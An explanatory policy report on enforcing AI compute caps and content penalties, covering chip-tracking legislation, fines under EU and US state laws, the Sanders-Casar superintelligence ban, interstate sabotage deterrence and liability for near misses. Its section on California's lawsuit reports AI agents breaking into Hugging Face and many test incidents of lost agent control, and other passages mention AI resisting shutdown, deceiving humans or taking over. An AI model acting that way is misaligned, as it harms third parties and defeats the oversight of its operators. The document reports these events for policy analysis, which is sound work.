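Congress has debated location verification since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require advanced chips to have a security mechanism before export, and exporters would have 180 days to comply after it became law. They would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification.

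The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed several kinds of mechanism, including ping-based checks and periodic inspections at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a dishonest owner could know when inspectors are coming and prepare. The criticism is sound, though Rehman has no legal training.

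Supporters then attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In 2025, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove a different chip bill from that year's defence package. This time the company had less influence. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, the day of Huang's public testimony.

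The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the US defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Related measures would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. As of 9 December, the tracking requirement was not yet law, but the House could vote that week, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days.

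If it passes, the United States will have a legal basis for checking where exported chips are. A worldwide cap would need much more than this. The March version applied to chips in foreign countries and aimed to detect diversion to "destinations of concern", but a cap would also have to cover chips inside the United States and China.

### Is tracking feasible, and is it safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated facilities and a location means little without context. Critics of the original 180-day deadline said that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

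Supporters reply that existing chips don't need a new design. James Petrie, a computing security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the necessary key. A firmware update could then add the ping. IAPS thought a full system might be ready in as little as six months. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes the same point about hardware and adds that companies could choose the method that suits them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that data centres that stay offline could use on-site audits.

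Nvidia's private view may have been closer to that of its critics. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had said it could build the safeguards. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the interview and notes that Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so his account alone does not settle the question.

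Nvidia's actions are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) quotes the company as aiming to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) says the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits.

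According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia's tracking software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses communication delays and other data to judge whether they are in authorised locations. This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but it doesn't establish how well they work against someone determined to defeat them. The 100,000 chips are also only about 0.5% of Epoch AI's world total. Nvidia runs the software, which is the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

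The security objection is that any chip-tracking function might give attackers a way in, or frighten customers who suspect that it does more than report a location. Nvidia has said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. Locating a chip by ping requires none of these, since the chip only has to prove its identity and answer quickly. But new firmware can contain mistakes, and a foreign customer has to trust that the update does only what the company promises.

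The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. That wording would stop the government from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid a company from adding one.

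When Transformer wrote about the bill, Chinese authorities had already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently in part because of the bill. Nvidia responded by publicly denying that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Some American critics fear that mandatory tracking would push foreign buyers towards Huawei. Transformer judged that Huawei was far behind in both chip quality and supply, so few buyers could switch quickly, but the risk will grow as Chinese chips improve.

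Chinese suspicion is a larger obstacle for a worldwide cap than for export controls. The United States can require tracking as a condition of selling American chips, without China's agreement. A treaty would need that agreement, and China would find it difficult to join a system that began as a way to deny it chips. Chinese-made chips would also have to respond to pings, and both governments would have to trust the landmark servers and the records of where each chip belongs.

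## What would happen to those who break a cap?

No government has a general cap on training, so nobody can yet be punished for building too large a model. The closest penalties in force are fines on developers that cross a compute threshold but neglect the duties that come with it.

### Fines on companies today

The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets the state attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed maximums ten times as high but lowered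 them in a deal with the governor.

The state fines would have little financial effect on a leading developer. Fortune's account of a securities filing puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, or about $185 million a day.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 23 minutes |
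| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's turnover | About a day |

The European maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, which would equal 11 days of revenue for a company of constant size. It equals far fewer days for Anthropic because the company has grown so fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year at that rate, and 3% of that is $168 million.

The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall the model. Losing European customers would probably hurt more than the fine, but the provider would still have the model and could run it elsewhere.

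The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill that Congress has not passed, would fine developers at least $1 million for each day they failed to comply, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Congress Docket reports that it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A daily fine makes long defiance more expensive, but the minimum here is only about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. The bill would also have the government prepare options, including nationalisation, for the most extreme cases.

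Fines of this size may be enough to make a company file a report on time, but they would not stop a company that expected to earn billions from a forbidden model.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much harsher penalties. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who break or evade these rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It does not define that phrase, which Gizmodo takes to mean forcibly shutting down and dissolving a company.

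The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all said that they would stop or delay their work if it outpaced their ability to keep it safe, but the sponsors want to compel them by law because, they say, the companies have taken no meaningful steps to honour those promises.

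A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the law. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

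The pause is in effect a temporary compute cap at about the level of GPT-4. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The department could presumably punish a company by revoking its charter, without convicting anyone.

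Prison deters differently from a fine because a company can't serve the sentence for its staff. If each of the hundreds of people on a frontier project risked years in prison, some would refuse to take part and others would report the project. This makes the threat strongest against companies with many employees, which are also the developers most likely to reach a high cap.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes its odds in the Republican-controlled Congress as long, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, that might win some Republican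 votes.

Some people who want stronger regulation also oppose the ban. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Marcus wrote this on the day the sponsors announced the bill, before they released its text.

### Would the ban cover AI that already exists?

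Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. The objection is serious because the bill carries 20-year sentences, and the official summary gives it some support. The summary defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the bill was announced. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could have made a reasonable case that such a model met the summary's definition.

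The text that the sponsors released on 23 September is narrower. Stan reports that a system counts as superintelligence if it beats human performance, rather than just matching it, in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It is much harder to argue that current models meet either test.

But another part of the bill text bans any system that has even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. METR's finding that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that some existing models already have the first characteristic. The sponsors evidently think so, since they said in their September press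 release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason's objection therefore holds for the precursor clause, even though the revised definition of superintelligence largely avoids that objection.

Roll Call reported that when the sponsors unveiled the text in September, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. A specialised medical system might well have none of the six characteristics. The general-purpose models that most people use would be at much greater risk of being paused.

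The clause covers possessing and funding a system as well as developing or deploying one. Read literally, it could apply to someone who keeps a downloaded model with a listed ability. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, which in criminal law usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A company that tests its model and publishes evidence that the model might help someone make a biological weapon would be documenting that it knew of the risk. Unless the law protected such tests, companies would have a reason to do fewer of them.

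Developers can calculate a training run's FLOP before they start, so they can tell whether it would break a compute cap. Under a ban on abilities, they could commit the offence before knowing that they had, which makes a cap better suited to criminal law in this respect.

### How states could punish one another

American courts have little power over a project that another government supports on its own soil, so a worldwide cap would need some way to make governments comply. According to the Center for American Progress, on 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave rivalry with China as the reason for not slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

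MIRI's draft treaty sets out increasingly severe responses. Its members would first use export controls to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the agreement. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members would try diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. After that, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues justify this by pointing to past interventions against countries that violated arms-control and nonproliferation agreements.

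Three of the best-known attempts to stop nuclear programmes caused some delays, but none ended a programme permanently. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006, and the country has tested five more weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq then pursued a secret programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

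*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate every other country, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and secret tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to bombing the sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think that states can already deter one another this way because they are capable of sabotage, and that governments should make this deterrence more stable.

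Trade restrictions are a less violent form of pressure. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026, written with Simon Goldstein) argues that China will never agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual deal, so the pressure would begin before any agreement existed.

### Finding the culprit

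Any of these threats can deter a government only if it expects others to detect a violation, identify who was responsible, and respond soon and forcefully enough to deny it the project's benefits.

MIRI's treaty has the most developed plan for detecting violations, combining inspections, chip tracking and national intelligence. Its main weakness is that it might miss hidden clusters. If inspectors can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a government might reasonably bet that they wouldn't find the one it built.

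Without a treaty, targets for sabotage would be harder to identify, because nobody has to admit inspectors. Spies would need to find a project and work out whether it was a bid for superintelligence or ordinary commercial development. Much of the difference might lie in training methods, which don't show up in satellite images or power readings. Rivals could also disagree about when a project had gone too far. A compute cap would help by giving both sides a definite limit, though they would still have to agree on whether someone had crossed it.

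Restricting trade is simpler at the start, because the United States would know whether China had joined a deal. After that, the United States would need the same inspections as any other treaty member to know whether China was complying.

It can be hard to establish who is responsible for a forbidden training run even after inspectors find it. The cluster might be in one country and belong to a company from another, while a customer in a third rents it through an intermediary. Any government involved could claim that a private company had acted alone. MIRI's treaty partly deals with this by making each government responsible for locating the chips in its territory, but most countries would still have to agree on who is guilty before imposing sanctions.

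Tampering is less likely to start a war if the victim can't tell who did it, but a state that doesn't know it is being punished has no reason to change its behaviour. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer might mistake sabotage for a technical fault and start again, or blame an innocent country for a real fault.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

The threats in MIRI's treaty are most believable against smaller countries, which depend on American, Chinese or allied suppliers for chips. The treaty is much weaker against the United States and China. They would start as the only members of its governing council, so if one broke the cap, the other would have to lead the response.

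The historical cases are a poor guide to the United States and China because both have nuclear weapons. Israel could bomb Osirak, and whoever released Stuxnet could attack Iran, without fearing nuclear retaliation. The American and Chinese governments might each believe that the other would risk a cyberattack but doubt that it would bomb a data centre. A government that believed this could protect its computers against hackers and keep breaking the cap.

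Trade threats are believable in that both countries have carried them out. In April 2025, the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. By mid-May, the two governments had agreed to cut most of the new tariffs. Each had shown it could hurt the other, but neither was willing to bear the damage for long. China might expect the United States to give way again if throttling hurt American businesses.

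China would also have to believe that the United States would comply with a deal. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and promised to keep America's lead over China, as Roll Call reported. A Chinese official could easily conclude that a pacing deal was a way to preserve that lead. China's rare-earth controls might make an agreement more balanced by letting China punish an American violation too.

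### How long would there be to act?

A government could also break the cap openly, by expelling inspectors and taking over the data centres they monitored. It would already have the chips, electricity and buildings. The times below are for the main training run, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation.

| H100s taken over | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
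| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1 million | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 5 million | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days |

The last row is optimistic for the violator, because 5 million chips would be spread over many sites and would probably work together less efficiently. Preparing the data and refining the model afterwards would add weeks or months. The country might also be short of experienced staff if a treaty had banned AI research for years. Still, economic sanctions often take much longer to work than such a project would take to finish. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted the main limits on it in July 2015.

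Scher and colleagues recognise the danger of a quick breakout. The safest response would be to decommission the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Their optimism is more convincing for a country with 100,000 chips than for the United States or China, which could seize far more chips.

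A middle option would be to keep the chips but make a takeover slower. Governments could divide the chips into small groups with slow connections, or place some in countries that would have to consent to their removal. Each measure would give other countries more time but make the chips less useful for permitted work.

Cyberattacks can be fast enough, but only if the attacker has prepared. It may take months to get into a well-protected network, so a state that wanted to stop its rival's training run within days would have to break in beforehand. The rival might discover the intrusion while it was obeying the cap. It would then have to decide whether the intruder was preparing to enforce the agreement or to start a war.

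### When enforcement could start a war

A country might reasonably mistake an attack meant only to stop a training run for an attempt to disable its defences before a wider assault. The data centre under attack may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces as well as an AI developer, and the power station that supplies it may also supply a city. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore recommend keeping large AI data centres away from cities and making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

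The threat of attack also undermines inspections. An air force could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets, so a government that feared sabotage would have a reason to bury its clusters, scatter them or leave some off the list. This makes it difficult to rely on inspections and sabotage together, especially between rivals who don't yet trust each other.

An attack could also follow from a mistake. Routine checks at a large site would probably produce some false alarms, and the government running the site might not be able to explain all of them quickly. If the suspected training run could finish in a few days, rival governments would feel pressure to act before they were sure. That pressure would grow as the time between a violation and a dangerous model got shorter.

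The Center for American Progress has proposed that American and Chinese officials set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and define which security threats would require both countries to slow down. Neither step requires a cap. The phone line would be most useful in the hours after an alarm, when one government has to decide whether the other is training a forbidden model or has a faulty sensor.

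## Can penalties for harmful content prevent catastrophe?

To punish someone for harmful AI content, a government needs a law, evidence and an offender within reach of a court, but it doesn't have to find a hidden data centre. Most cases so far concern fabricated sexual images, so they show how penalties work against serious but limited harms. Using penalties to prevent an engineered pandemic would be much harder.

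### Whom can the law punish, and for what?

Several parties usually contribute to harmful AI content. A developer builds the model, an app maker may build a website around it, a user requests the material, and a platform spreads it. The law can hold each responsible for something different.

| Who | Punishable act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Making or publishing the material | US prison terms for publishing intimate deepfakes |
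| Platform | Failing to remove it | US 48-hour removal deadline |
| App maker or model developer | Offering a system that makes it, or failing to build in safeguards | EU ban on "nudification" apps |
| Model developer | Endangering the public | California's suit against OpenAI |

Punishing users targets the people who chose to do harm, but there may be thousands of them, many anonymous. Developers are fewer and usually richer, but to punish one, a court has to decide how much misuse it should have foreseen and prevented.

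### Laws now in force

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, has applied since 2 December 2026. It forbids selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court.

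The EU AI Act's maximum fine for violating its ban on AI nudification apps is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures are more than twice the maximums for general-purpose model providers that neglect their duties under the Act. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that providers of image tools must build in safeguards and that the ban also covers users. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts purely personal use from the duties it places on users, so many individuals may be liable only under national criminal law.

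The EU acted partly because its older rules took effect too late. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography, but found live manipulated images of only eight. They blamed rules that rely on victims to find and report the images, and that impose the strictest duties on the largest platforms even though most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites.

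In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone, including deepfakes, without their consent. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. If a platform misses the deadline, victims can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The Act punishes publishing an image but not making one, so it doesn't directly ban nudification apps.

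An older federal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers material that could contribute to a catastrophe. It forbids teaching people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to do so, with the intent that someone use it in a federal crime of violence. It also forbids giving a particular person this instruction or information while knowing they plan to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

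Prosecutors can use this law before anyone is hurt. In 2020, a court sentenced an American soldier, Jarrett William Smith, to 30 months in prison for distributing bomb-making instructions online, some of them to an undercover FBI agent. The law's requirement of intent or knowledge protects chemistry teachers and journalists, but it also excludes most AI developers. A company that carelessly releases a model able to design a pathogen doesn't intend an attack or know which of its users is planning one.

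### What enforcement has achieved

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Individual users were the first to face consequences. The technology site Techdirt reports that police arrested several people for using Grok to make such material, in some cases after X reported them. xAI, which developed Grok, sued one user while people depicted in the images were suing xAI.

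Regulators have moved more slowly against the companies. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit material on Grok. By October, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law.

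The investigation has nonetheless changed X's behaviour. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X changed its systems to block pornography for children and users who hadn't verified their age.

The European Commission's Grok investigation was still open in December. An earlier, unrelated Commission case against X took two years to produce a fine of €120 million. The threat of a fine had not led X to look carefully for the danger beforehand. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

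Small websites are harder to reach with penalties. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU ban took effect. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. None of the sites refused a realistic AI-generated test photograph because of its content, and six produced a nude from it for free. The photograph didn't show a real person, so the test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law. However, they mostly relied on users ticking a box to say they had consent.

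One day is too short to judge a ban, but some governments weren't ready for it. Austria, for example, had not named an enforcement authority, according to the Green politicians quoted in APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one of the ten sites seemed to have gone offline, and that it was subject to Estonian law. This suggests that the ban works best on operators inside the EU.

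Authorities have penalized smaller operators far less than the law allows. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in 2024. By mid-2025, ten sites had gone offline or blocked Californian users, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 in September for lacking age checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The provider then introduced the checks. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites when the 48-hour US deadline took effect.

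### When does a fine deter?

A fine deters an offender who cares only about money if the chance of having to pay it, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from the offence. Suppose a nudification site would make €2 million from illegal images and risks the full €35 million fine. Breaking the law stops being worthwhile once the chance of paying the fine exceeds 2/35, or about 6%.

Suppose the owner keeps most of the money abroad, so authorities could seize only €3 million. The chance of punishment would then have to exceed 67%. If the owner expected to settle for $100,000, even certain punishment would cost much less than the offence earned.

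When offenders can't or won't pay the existing maximum fine, catching more of them helps but raising the fine doesn't. Daniel Nagin's review of the evidence on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found that a greater certainty of being caught deters people more reliably than a harsher sentence. This favours putting pressure on the app stores, search engines, payment companies and hosts that nudification sites depend on, because these companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose. Shultz and colleagues recommend giving app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars a legal duty to check whom they serve.

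### Why this fails for a catastrophe

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion expects to earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model early. The early release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected harm is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected legal loss is only $1 billion, and it would still profit on average from releasing early.

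The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and engages in too much of the dangerous activity. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because much of the coverage would be for harm it would never have to pay for.

Penalties may be impossible to enforce after a catastrophe because the company might be bankrupt, or because the company, its executives and the court might not have survived. Fear of dying gives executives a reason to be careful even without legal penalties, but it won't restrain those who think the risk is tiny or expect a rival to take it anyway.

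Some offenders don't care about punishment. In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Japan has the death penalty, and it executed 13 members of the cult, including its leader, 23 years after the attack.

Courts and legislators usually find out that a penalty is too low because people keep offending, and then they raise it. A first catastrophe could be severe enough to leave them no chance to do so.

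In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after harm and rules that apply in advance. Two usually favour lawsuits. The party running the risk often knows more about it than a regulator does, and the legal system spends nothing on the many cases in which no harm occurs. The other two favour regulation. The party may be unable to pay, or may escape being sued because the harm is widely spread, appears late or is hard to trace.

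Under Shavell's analysis, liability suits harm from fabricated images on a large platform fairly well, because the company understands its own systems, can pay damages, and is easy to identify. The case for regulation is stronger for a pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen, because the damage would exceed any company's assets and investigators might never learn which model helped. But AI developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favors liability even in this case. Shavell expected that the best policy would often combine liability and regulation.

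### Paying for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making AI companies liable for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. The company would then pay for that risk through a series of smaller cases, while the company still exists. Weil would also hold developers liable for certain harms even if they were careful, and require them to carry insurance.

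Suppose the company in the earlier example has a 1-in-20 chance of causing a near miss with $50 million of damage. The punitive award for each near miss should equal the expected harm from the catastrophe divided by the chance of a near miss.

| Chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe | Expected harm | Company's expected loss from the catastrophe | Award needed per near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10 million | $20 billion |
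| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 million | $200 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $1 billion | $2 trillion |

At the lowest risk, the proposal works well. The company could pay the $20 billion award, and the threat of paying it would give the company a reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the danger. At the highest risk, the award is twice what the company is worth, so the company again could not pay in full. Insurance would help only up to the policy limit, and no insurer could cover $2 trillion.

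American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The smallest award in the table is 400 times the damage. An earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), offers some support for a higher ratio. The Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm.

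A jury would also need a credible estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but experts' estimates differ by factors of thousands. The proposal works only if near misses happen before a catastrophe, because courts would have nothing to punish if an AI system behaved well until it was able to take over.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Because the harm was limited, the case is a good test of whether existing law can punish a developer for a near miss.

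California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for interfering with rights a community shares. It alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

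The penalty for unfair practices is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and California is suing two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once for each entity, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 242,000 violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, though it may be hard to show how much profit came from a safety test.

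The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models, which is probably more important than the money the state is seeking. Such an order would resemble regulation, but it would bind only one company, and a judge rather than a specialist agency would write it.

A lawsuit against OpenAI could also take a long time. In 2000, Santa Clara County brought a public nuisance case against lead-paint makers, and other California counties and cities later joined. An appeals court upheld most of a ruling against three of the companies in 2017, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI would probably replace its current models many times during a case that long.

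At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI on different claims, Boone reports, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. Florida's suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also asks the court in its complaint to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability could make executives more cautious, but their own money would cover little of a trillion-dollar harm.

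### What happens to lawful speech?

A platform that can be penalized for leaving material online, but not for removing it, has a reason to remove too much. Under the Take It Down Act, the maximum civil penalty in 2025 was about $53,000 per violation. If a platform saw even a 1-in-10,000 chance of that penalty, keeping a disputed image would have an expected cost of about $5, far more than most posts earn in advertising. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

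Germany tested a similar incentive on a large scale with its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in 2018. Large platforms had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and risked fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. Even with that risk, YouTube removed only about 27% of the items reported under the law in the first half of 2018, and Twitter about 11%.

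Those figures exclude posts that platforms removed under their own rules, which they may have tightened because of the law. In 2024, the research group The Future of Free Speech examined comments deleted from selected Facebook pages and YouTube channels and judged that more than 98% of those from Germany were legal. But platforms and page owners delete spam and insults for many reasons, and the group couldn't isolate the law's effect.

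NetzDG also appears to have done some good. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, found that posts became less hateful and that attacks on refugees fell slightly more in places with more far-right social media use.

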